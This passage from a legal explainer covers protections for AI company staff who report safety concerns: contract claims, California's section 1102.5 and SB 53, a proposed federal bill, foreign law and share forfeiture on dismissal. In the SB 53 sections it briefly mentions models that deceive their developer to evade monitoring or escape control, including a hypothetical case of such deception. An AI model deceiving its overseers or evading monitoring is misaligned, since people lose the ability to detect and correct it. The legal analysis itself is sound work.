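Even if the researcher proves a breach of contract, she can recover only contract damages, which aim to put her where she would have been if the company had kept its word. In *Foley*, the California Supreme Court refused to allow tort damages, which can include compensation for distress and punishment of the employer. If she earned $400,000 a year and found an equally well-paid job after three months, her lost salary would be $100,000. She would normally have to pay her own lawyer. Her unvested shares could be worth far more, but whether she could recover them is a separate dispute.

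When *Foley* was decided, Interactive Data's lawyer called it "a significant victory" for employers, while Foley's lawyer said employees without a union would have "no real avenue of redress" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The newspaper also reported that lawyers paid from a share of the award were expected to avoid such cases. A researcher at an AI company can probably afford a lawyer, but she will also find another job quickly, which reduces what she can claim.

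### Claims outside the contract

#### Promissory estoppel

Even if the policy is not a contract, a court may enforce a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed by relying on it. This doctrine, called promissory estoppel, can apply even if no law covers the concern she raised. The researcher would claim that she sent the email because the company had promised not to punish her for it.

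The company would argue that nobody who had signed an at-will letter could reasonably rely on the policy. The employee would also have to show that the promise affected her decision to report. Many people who report dangers would do so with or without a pledge, and she weakens her claim if she tells the court that her conscience gave her no choice.

#### The covenant of good faith

California law adds to every contract a covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other side unfairly of what the contract gives them. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Guz*, the covenant gives almost no help to an employee dismissed for honest reporting. It cannot make the pledge a term of the contract, and if the pledge is already a term, the employee can sue for breach without the covenant. The main exception, in a footnote to *Guz*, is for an employer that dismisses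 someone to cheat her out of a benefit she is clearly entitled to, such as pay she has already earned.

#### Public policy

The most valuable common-law claim does require a law that supports the employee's concern. An employer commits a tort if it dismisses someone, even an at-will employee, in violation of a fundamental public policy. The claim grew out of cases in which employers dismissed one man for refusing to lie to a legislative committee and another for refusing to fix prices. A court can award tort damages without proof that the company promised the employee anything.

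Foley lost on this claim. The court held that his warning about his supervisor served only his employer's private interest, while the tort protects duties owed to the public at large. The researcher could argue that her concern is for the public, since the untested model could manipulate people outside the company. But the court later decided a question *Foley* had left open, holding that the public policy must have a basis in a constitution or statute, or in regulations made under one. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), it allowed the claim of an inspector who had complained to his managers that their company was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection, because federal aviation safety regulations supported it. The researcher has only the company's own framework to rely on, so her claim would probably fail.

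#### Deception

A company that never meant to keep its promise may have committed fraud. The researcher's concern would not have to involve a violation of law, but she would need evidence of what executives intended when they made the promise, such as a message in which one of them called the pledge just a press release. A company that meant to keep its promise in 2024 but broke it in 2026 has not committed this kind of fraud. A lie about why the company dismissed her would not usually help her either, because the California Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. Up-Right* (1993) that a false statement made to bring about a dismissal does not normally support a fraud claim on its own.

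The pledge is also a public statement, and false public statements can break consumer-protection and unfair-competition laws. These laws are more useful to officials than to an employee. To sue under California's unfair competition law, she must have lost money or property because of the practice, and she can generally recover only what the company took from her, not damages. The state could seek penalties, but it would need to show that the public promise was misleading, and one broken promise might not be enough.

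The researcher therefore has a contract claim that depends on overcoming the terms of her offer letter, with an estoppel claim as a fallback. She would have a fraud claim only with unusually good evidence. If SB 53 had required the skipped test, she could probably add the public-policy claim, as well as any protection the statute gave her.

### Terms that cut against the pledge

An employee will probably have signed other terms along with the offer letter, such as a confidentiality agreement. That agreement can give the employer a lawful reason to dismiss her if she copied test results to a private account to prove her point. In 2024, according to Transformer, OpenAI insiders complained of agreements so restrictive that staff seemed to need permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

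An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is often faster, but it usually has no jury, little right of appeal and no public judgment. If a company broke its pledge, other employees might never learn of it. Arbitration may also be one reason the law on these pledges is unsettled, because private rulings set no precedent.

After Sarah Wynn-Williams, Meta's former policy director, published a critical book about Facebook, the company enforced an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting it. Transformer reports that she later appeared on a London stage and mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near the subject of Meta.

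Disclaimers can occasionally hurt the employer. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) cites a 2012 case in which a court refused to enforce an arbitration clause in a staff handbook, partly because the employer had written that the handbook was not meant to create a contract. An employer can avoid this result by having staff sign a separate arbitration agreement, which puts their promise to arbitrate in a signed contract while its own promise not to retaliate stays in a policy.

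### The Google DeepMind clause

The sharpest recent dispute over such terms concerns Google DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clause in Britain, where employers cannot dismiss at will as they generally can in the United States.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, signed such a clause in a confidentiality agreement in 2024. By his account, he challenged it in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026, and nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work. IBTimes UK reports that he published the clause on 21 October, complaining that it banned all criticism forever and made no exception for legally protected disclosures.

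Sofia Liguori gave her BBC interview on the same day. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she too had resigned over military work. Her objections included Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon and Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. She told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she had always been prepared to be dismissed for her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". A pledge that covers only dismissal and other employment decisions would not have addressed her fear of being sued.

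After other UK staff found the clause in their own contracts, dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji referring to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Two current employees spoke to the Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. Both asked for anonymity because they feared what the company might do.

Google promised on 30 October not to enforce the clause against people who leave, and on 3 November it confirmed that its terms for new hires no longer extend the ban past the end of employment. The ban still applies to new hires while they work there, and Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts, as the employees want.

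Google defended itself by pointing to its internal channels for raising concerns. It had also told the BBC that its workplace policies prohibit retaliation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. So some employees were covered by a policy against retaliation but had a contract that forbade them from ever criticising the company.

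British law limits the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term in a worker's agreement void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of a list of failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than reports to the employer. A DeepMind engineer who told a regulator about a dangerous product could probably ignore the clause. If she gave an interview arguing that a lawful military contract was immoral, the clause might still apply.

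Google's assurance would fill much of that gap if it lasted. An English court might well stop Google from suing someone who had relied on it. But Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) notes that promising not to enforce a term is different from deleting it. Google could probably withdraw the assurance for future criticism by giving reasonable notice, and a later executive might want to. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose very little by amending the contracts.

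### The case for keeping discretion

Employers have real reasons to resist binding promises. A company building a new product has to reorganise often, and it cannot defend every change before a jury. Starr and Lippner (2000), writing for employers' lawyers in *Implied Covenants*, complained that California courts before *Guz* had gone too far by using the covenant of good faith to turn at-will jobs into jobs that an employer could end only for just cause. An enforceable pledge could bring back some of that restriction. An employee who expected a bad review could report a safety concern first, and her manager might then be afraid to dismiss her for any reason.

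Spider's Web notes that a critic inside the company may also misjudge a risk, miss the business context or oppose a lawful decision. If the researcher's team skipped the persuasion test because an earlier test had covered the same ground, executives should be able to hear her out, disagree and go ahead with the launch.

These are good arguments against promising an employee a job for life or a veto over launches, but they are weaker against enforcing a promise not to retaliate, which forbids only one reason for dismissal and leaves the company free to overrule her. The worry about opportunistic reports is more serious, but the company can deal with it by requiring good faith and keeping honest records of poor performance. It would need those records anyway wherever a statute protects the report.

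An employer also benefits from publishing a pledge. In *Guz*, the California Supreme Court observed that formal policies can improve morale and loyalty and help a company compete for staff. If the company keeps the right to dismiss someone for making a report it invited, the employee takes nearly all the risk. It would then be sensible for her to treat the pledge as a statement of the company's current intentions, and to find out what legal protection she would have if they changed.

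## Which safety reports the law protects

Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, where legal protection for employees starts with section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids employers of every kind to retaliate against an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law. She can sue without proving that the company promised her anything, and the at-will clause in her offer letter is no defence.

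California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects an employee's safety report only if she can connect it to a statute or regulation, while a pledge like OpenAI's goes further. Recent legislation is meant to close this gap, either by creating legal duties for AI developers, whose violations employees could then report, or by protecting reports of danger even when nobody has broken a rule.

### California's general whistleblower statute

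In the 2026 wording reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*, Section 1102.5 covers an employee's reports to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. It therefore covers the researcher's internal email to the people who decide on the launch, just as it would cover a letter to the state's Attorney General. It probably doesn't cover a complaint to a friend on another team, and it does not list journalists.

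An employee's belief does not have to be correct, only objectively reasonable, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide from the law firm Work Lawyers. The good-faith test in OpenAI's pledge is similar, but the statute requires her to reasonably believe that someone is breaking the law, not just that a safety concern needs more attention.

The section also applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, so a company cannot argue that a tester who reported a failed test is unprotected because she was doing her job. It also covers a report to someone who already knew about the violation. The California Supreme Court held this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), where a nightclub worker had complained to the owner about her own unpaid wages. The researcher's manager had heard her concerns before she put them in writing,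 so without that decision the company might have argued that her email disclosed nothing.

A company that retaliates risks a civil fine of up to $10,000 for each act, according to Shouse Law, another California firm. That sum is trivial for a large AI developer, but the employee's damages could be much larger, and the company may also have to pay her lawyer.

The section gives little protection to someone who reports a danger that no law forbids. The exception is unsafe working conditions, which CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for university staff, lists alongside violations of statutes and regulations. This exception helps a technician who reports fumes in the laboratory but is unlikely to help a researcher who thinks a model endangers the public. Before 2026, the section was also unlikely to cover most concerns about unfinished safeguards at a Californian developer, and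 employees who raised them often had only the company's pledge to protect them.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53 has two main parts. One requires AI developers to publish information about severe risks and report serious incidents. The other adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code. Both apply to frontier developers. The enacted text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A few duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

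#### Covered employees

The new chapter protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Critical safety incidents include:

- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this leads to injury or damage;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
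- a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A researcher who tests a model before launch almost certainly qualifies for protection, while a recruiter does not. Engineers who keep the training computers running and product managers who sit in on risk meetings are harder to classify, and their status may depend on job descriptions the company wrote. The chapter does not cover contractors and outside evaluators who are not the developer's employees.

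#### Dangers and violations

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports that the developer has violated the law's transparency requirements. It also protects her if she reports that a catastrophic risk makes the developer's work a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, whether or not the developer has broken any rule. In both cases, she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

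The protection for danger reports is the bigger change, but the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
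- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that worsened the delusions of thousands of users in separate conversations would not meet the single-incident requirement. A model that is dangerously good at persuading people would not normally fit the list either. The researcher in the opening example also has a problem, because a model that helps human criminals break into networks is not acting without human oversight. If she thinks the model could carry out a large attack by itself, she should say so in the email.

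SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers catastrophic risks from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including those too small to trigger the duty to publish a framework. In this respect it is broader than the rest of the law.

#### Who may receive the report

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The last group is smaller than under section 1102.5, because a compliance lawyer with no responsibility for safety incidents may not be a covered employee. An employee who takes a concern to Compliance is therefore safer if she also copies her manager, even if that is awkward.

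California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports from developers and the public, but SB 53 does not list it among the recipients for whistleblower reports. An employee who reported to it would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests, though the Attorney General's office may share them with the governor, the Legislature or federal agencies after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Attorney General's office must publish anonymised information each year about the reports it has reviewed.

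#### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only act in good faith to use it. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses.

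OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for reviewing an AI safety concern, but the law requires the company to send monthly updates to a covered employee who reports a qualifying concern through the statutory channel. She must act in good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported belief could therefore use the channel and still lose a retaliation case.

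#### Notice and remedies

Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending one each year and having staff acknowledge it. They may not adopt a policy or contract that prevents a protected report. An employee who has read only the company's pledge may therefore have missed a notice that is more useful to her.

If the company retaliates, she can ask a court for a temporary order, which could put her back in her job while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. The burden of proof favours her, and if she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyer's fees.

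The chapter does not specify how to calculate damages or mention shares. Its remedies add to those in other California laws, so a dismissed researcher would probably also sue under section 1102.5.

### When breaking a framework breaks the law

A large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates SB 53, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalty is small for these companies, but making the failure illegal matters to their staff, because an employee who reports that her team has skipped a step in the framework is now reporting a breach of state law.

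An employee without safety duties may also be protected. Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of any state statute, and SB 53 expressly preserves the right of other employees to report violations under Section 1102.5. An accountant who sees that the company has not paid for a required outside test could report this on the same legal basis as a safety researcher, but without the special chapter's channel and remedies.

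The Midas Project made an accusation of this kind in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, arguing that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework. OpenAI denied it. An OpenAI employee who reported the same thing internally would have needed only reasonable cause to believe it to be protected, even if OpenAI turned out to be right.

Timing is one thing that can weaken this protection. SB 53 protects a report that the developer "has violated" the Act, but the researcher is writing before Thursday's launch, and the company does not break a rule requiring safeguards before release until it releases the model. A court might well protect her anyway, since the Legislature directed courts to read the Act liberally, and it would make little sense to protect her only after the launch. Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something that would break the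 law. Still, she would be safer if she could point to a step the company has already missed, such as an overdue review.

The company may also have several documents that look like a framework. If an Anthropic employee reports a concern under the Frontier Compliance Framework, the statute could protect her report but no published promise would, while the reverse could be true under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Before writing the report, she should check which document contains the rule she has in mind, and cite both if both do.

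It is also unclear whether SB 53 requires developers to keep commitments on risks other than catastrophic ones. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. If a developer publishes one document that also promises tests of persuasion, an employee could argue that the duty to comply covers the whole document. The company would answer that persuasion falls outside the definition. The wording favors the company, which is why the researcher dismissed over the missing persuasion test had to rely on her contract.

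A developer may also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. An employee could therefore report a breach of a rule that executives had already dropped. Her belief that a breach occurred would probably still be reasonable if nobody had told her about the change. Over time, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by writing vaguer rules, which leaves employees with less to report.

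SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large frontier developers from making them about compliance with their frameworks. If the company launches the model and announces that the required safeguards are in place, the researcher can report the announcement as well as the launch. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

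### The argument over SB 53's narrow definition

Critics of the whistleblower chapter mainly object that late amendments narrowed it. The version of SB 53 Senator Scott Wiener announced in late February 2025 counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks as employees. The final version excludes them and reserves the special protections for employees with safety responsibilities. Critics argue that people outside the safety team can also notice a serious problem, and may be more willing to report it because they do not answer to the manager who approved the launch.

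Luskin (2025) still called the law a step forward in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, crediting it with requiring a secure channel, protecting internal reports and making companies inform staff of their rights.

The best defence of the narrower definition is that section 1102.5 still protects other employees. Wiener also had political reasons to compromise, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his more ambitious bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. A limited definition also makes clear whom companies must notify, although they could easily have sent the notice to everyone.

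That defence works for reports of violations but not for reports of danger. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team finds that a model has been deceiving the developer's monitoring system. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report such an incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Until the deadline passes, the engineer may know about a serious danger without having any violation to report. A covered employee who reported it on the first day could claim the new protection, while the engineer would have to find another violation or rely on the company's pledge.

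### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect many of the people whom SB 53 leaves out. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The U.S. Congress' official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists senators from both parties as sponsors, and the House has a companion bill. Grassley's reason was that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI company staff from approaching the federal government. Twenty-two organisations signed a letter supporting him, as his office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

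The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect them when they report what they reasonably believe is a security vulnerability that might let outsiders steal AI technology, a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the US Attorney General, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem.

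Unlike SB 53, the bill has no threshold of 50 victims and no short list of ways a model must cause harm. The researcher who worried about persuasion would have a real argument for protection under it. So might an employee who reported that a chatbot was encouraging users' delusions. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) uses that example to explain why the bill matters.

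The bill before the U.S. Congress would bar an employer from discharging, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a covered person, "or in any other manner" discriminating against her. The ban would also cover how the employer treats her after she leaves, which matters to someone who fears a bad reference. A successful claimant could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An agreement signed in advance could not waive these rights or force her into arbitration.

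#### Proposed changes

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed criticism of the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They want Congress to pass it but propose a long list of amendments. The most important concerns the wording on a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger. If the report involved neither a breach of federal law nor a security vulnerability, an employee would have to show a reasonable belief both that the danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. Even a superficial response would let the company argue that it had responded appropriately.

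In the opening example, the researcher's manager listened to her and concluded that the previous model's safeguards were good enough. The company would call that an appropriate response, and the court would have to assess the judgment she was challenging. Giving a company the chance to fix a problem before an employee goes to Congress makes some sense, but the bill could require a prior internal report in some cases without making protection depend on how well the company answered it. Gitau and colleagues are probably right to propose deleting the phrase, since federal employees already have protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger, with no such condition.

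They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Under the current draft, a researcher who reported a violation of SB 53 would not be reporting a breach of federal law. She might still qualify for protection by describing the danger, but then the bill's wording about the company's response would apply.

By the same analysis, outside evaluators might have no protection, because their employer is a testing organisation that may have a partnership with the developer but no paid contract. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also protect people who help a colleague make a report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful.

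Several proposals address pressure that back pay cannot relieve. An engineer on an employer-sponsored visa could lose her right to stay in the country as well as her job, so Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and giving her temporary protection while her complaint is pending. They would ban contract terms that discourage reports, let courts intervene early, and protect public disclosure when other channels fail or a danger is imminent. They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

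Their proposed penalties are more contentious. A company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual who wilfully retaliated could go to prison. A fine tied to revenue would at least get a large developer's attention. But the prospect of prison might make managers afraid to discipline anyone who had ever raised a concern, even for unrelated misconduct, and it could lose the bill votes.

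#### Status

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that skips the usual steps if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500, so employees cannot rely on it yet. It will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's support from both parties should help if its sponsors reintroduce it, but Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship when Republicans lose their majority.

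### Securities law and companies preparing to list

A safety concern can also involve securities fraud. If a developer tells investors that it completes certain tests before every release, a researcher who knows that it skips them may have evidence of fraud, provided the false statement would matter to investors. A danger that the company has fully disclosed to investors is not fraud, however alarming it is.

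Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, including to a supervisor. American staff at Google and Meta can use it because their parent companies are listed. At a private developer, it normally applies only once the company's registration for a public offering takes effect. Courts and officials have read the law narrowly in the past. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

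The Dodd-Frank Act, which made that change, also protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including violations by private companies. But the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that an employee must have reported to the SEC to claim this protection. An employee at a private AI developer who tells only her manager about a misleading statement to investors would have to rely on state law instead.

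SEC Rule 21F-17 also prohibits anyone from impeding communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation. The rule can apply to an overbroad confidentiality agreement even if the agreement has never stopped anyone from reporting.

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it creates duties that an employee can accuse a developer of breaking. She would look mainly to section 740 of New York's Labor Law for protection against retaliation. That general statute covers reports to a supervisor or a public body. Since 2022 it has protected an employee who reasonably believes that a practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

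Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The state's general Whistleblower Act now protects employees who report what they believe in good faith to be lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

California therefore has the best-known AI whistleblower law but gives less protection than New York or Illinois to an employee who reports a danger that is neither illegal nor catastrophic. A researcher fired from a developer's Manhattan office for objecting to the missing persuasion test could argue that the danger was substantial and specific, while her colleague in San Francisco would have no equivalent claim. Her argument might fail, because evidence of what a persuasive model could do is often general, but a court would have to consider it.

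### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states carry out through their own statutes, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. It covers employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act.

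The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice for these developers lists harmful manipulation as one of the risks to examine. A researcher in Dublin who learns that her company skipped its persuasion test may therefore be able to report a suspected breach of EU law through the whistleblowing channel of the EU's AI Office. She would have less protection if the company had run every required test and she only disagreed with its conclusion.

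In the United Kingdom, an employee may not need to report a breach of a legal duty, because a protected disclosure can concern a danger to anyone's health or safety, even one that is only likely to arise. If she does report a breach, the duty can come from another country's law. So a DeepMind researcher in London who reported that Google had broken SB 53 could rely on British law to protect her from retaliation.

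She would have trouble finding an outside body to tell. British law names regulators who can receive protected reports, but each has its own field, and the country has no single AI regulator. Reporting to her employer is the simplest way to gain protection.

### Would federal pre-emption remove the state protections?

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state law with federal law. Several proposals would do this for AI, but none that has advanced so far explicitly targets whistleblower protection, so the danger to employees is less direct.

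Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would leave generally applicable law in place, according to the same outlet's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Section 1102.5 applies to all employers, so it should survive. SB 53's ban on retaliation also has a good chance of surviving, because it is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports.

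But the ban protects people who report violations of SB 53's transparency duties, which the bill would displace. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If a developer no longer had a state duty to follow its framework, an employee who reported a breach would no longer be reporting a violation of state law. SB 53 might still protect her, but only if she could describe a catastrophic danger.

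The FRONTIER Act could replace what it removed. It would require developers to write plans for managing severe risks, and section 1102.5 protects reports of federal as well as state violations. How much this protects employees depends largely on whether Congress requires companies to follow those plans or only to write them.

This has become less of a threat since the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. A stricter state law would presumably survive, though someone would have to decide whether California's framework duty is stricter than the federal version.

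President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous, but it cannot repeal SB 53. The administration has also lobbied against new state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill giving whistleblowers a right to sue passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

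### Five concerns and the laws that would cover them

The answers below assume that the employee has a reasonable belief and reports to a recipient the law recognises. Where both Californian columns contain "No", an employee in California with no federal claim must rely on the company's pledge.

| Concern | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's whistleblower chapter | Other laws in force | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it |
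|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company released a model without the safeguards against autonomous hacking that its SB 53 framework requires | Yes | Yes, for covered employees | New York, Illinois and UK: probably. EU: if the release also breaches EU law | Probably, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| A model could help someone make a biological weapon, although the company has followed its framework | No, unless the company broke another law | Yes, for covered employees, if the danger meets the catastrophic-risk test | New York, Illinois and UK: probably. EU: if there is a suspected breach | Probably, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
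| The company has not tested how well a model persuades people, and no American law requires the test | No | No | New York and Illinois: if the danger is substantial and specific. UK: if it threatens someone's health or safety. EU: if the AI Act requires the test | Possibly, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Executives told investors that safety tests were complete when they were not | Yes | Only if the statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Sarbanes-Oxley, if the company is listed. Dodd-Frank, after a report to the SEC | Probably, as a breach of federal law connected with AI |
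| An outside evaluator's employee finds that the developer published misleading test results | At most, against her own employer | No | EU: probably, if the results breach the AI Act | Probably not, unless she is also the developer's own contractor |

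## How dismissal affects vesting, vested shares and tender offers

A researcher with a strong retaliation claim can still lose more in shares on the day she is dismissed than a court is likely to award her. Her right to those shares usually depends on whether she still worked for the company on a certain date, and the rules seldom refer to the reason for a dismissal. Transformer argues that OpenAI's policy on raising concerns may not reassure staff enough to speak up, because most of them work at will and could lose valuable future payouts.

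A dismissed employee normally loses only her unvested shares. In 2024, however, former OpenAI staff learned that the company had also given itself power over vested shares.

### From the grant to the cash

Suppose a company grants a new researcher $4 million of shares that vest in 48 equal monthly parts. Each month of work earns her $83,333 in shares, valued at the grant-date price, on top of her salary.

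The grant usually consists of either restricted stock units (RSUs) or options. An RSU is a promise to give her a share once she has met certain conditions. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so she gains only if the share's value rises above that price.

Many plans begin with a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. If an employee's equity vests at $1 million a year with a 12-month cliff, and the company dismisses her at month 11, she leaves with nothing. Without the cliff, she would have kept about $917,000. A dismissal just before the cliff looks suspicious but isn't strong evidence of retaliation on its own, because a company is most likely to decide that it hired the wrong person during the first year.

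After the cliff, shares usually vest monthly or quarterly. If they vest quarterly and she leaves the day before a vesting date, she loses almost three months of shares, or about $250,000.

The table shows the value of the shares she would forfeit, both at the price on the day of the grant and if the price later rose by 64%.

| When the company dismisses her | Vested | Forfeited | Value of the forfeited shares after a 64% rise |
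|---|---|---|---|
| Month 11, with a 12-month cliff | Nothing | $4 million | $6.56 million |
| Month 11, with no cliff | $0.92 million | $3.08 million | $5.06 million |
| Month 18 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $4.1 million |
| Month 36 | $3 million | $1 million | $1.64 million |

A rise of 64% is modest by recent industry standards. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that selected shareholders, including current and former staff, could sell shares at about $25.91 each in a tender offer that Anthropic completed in April 2026. In November the company listed on the stock market at $83 a share, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. If her shares had risen by the same proportion, the $2.5 million she forfeited at month 18 would have been worth about $8 million. Prices can also fall, which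 would make her loss smaller.

#### Conditions tied to a sale or listing

At private companies, RSUs often have a second vesting condition: the company must go public or be acquired. This is mainly because staff in the United States owe income tax when the units vest, and they would struggle to pay it with shares they cannot sell.

A researcher dismissed at month 18 under such a plan would have met the time condition on $1.5 million of units but would not yet own any shares. She would usually receive the shares if the company listed before the units expired. She should check the plan's terms on dismissal for cause, meaning serious misconduct, because some plans then cancel even the units that have met the time condition. The company makes the first decision about what counts as cause, so a pretext of misconduct can cost her far more than a pretext of redundancy.

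Anthropic's RSUs appear to have had a listing condition. IBTimes UK reports that if the company had listed on 30 June 2026, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of accumulated RSU costs.

Options cause a different problem because a departing employee must usually pay to exercise them within a fixed period, often 90 days. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89 in June. Exercising 10,000 options at that price would cost $28,900 and, at the listing price, produce a paper gain of about $801,000. The employee might owe tax on that gain before she could sell enough shares to pay the tax bill. Some companies give departing employees several years to exercise their options, which can be worth more to a dismissed employee than a few extra months of vesting.

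#### Tender offers and repurchase rights

A company that arranges a tender offer largely controls its date, its price, who may take part and how much they may sell. Suppose the researcher dismissed at month 18 owns her vested shares outright, they have risen 64% to $2.46 million, and the company lets people sell up to 20% of their shares. She could raise $492,000 if the company included her. If it left her out, she would still own the shares but could not use them to pay rent or a lawyer. If the price then halved before the company listed, the shares she had wanted to sell would be worth $246,000.

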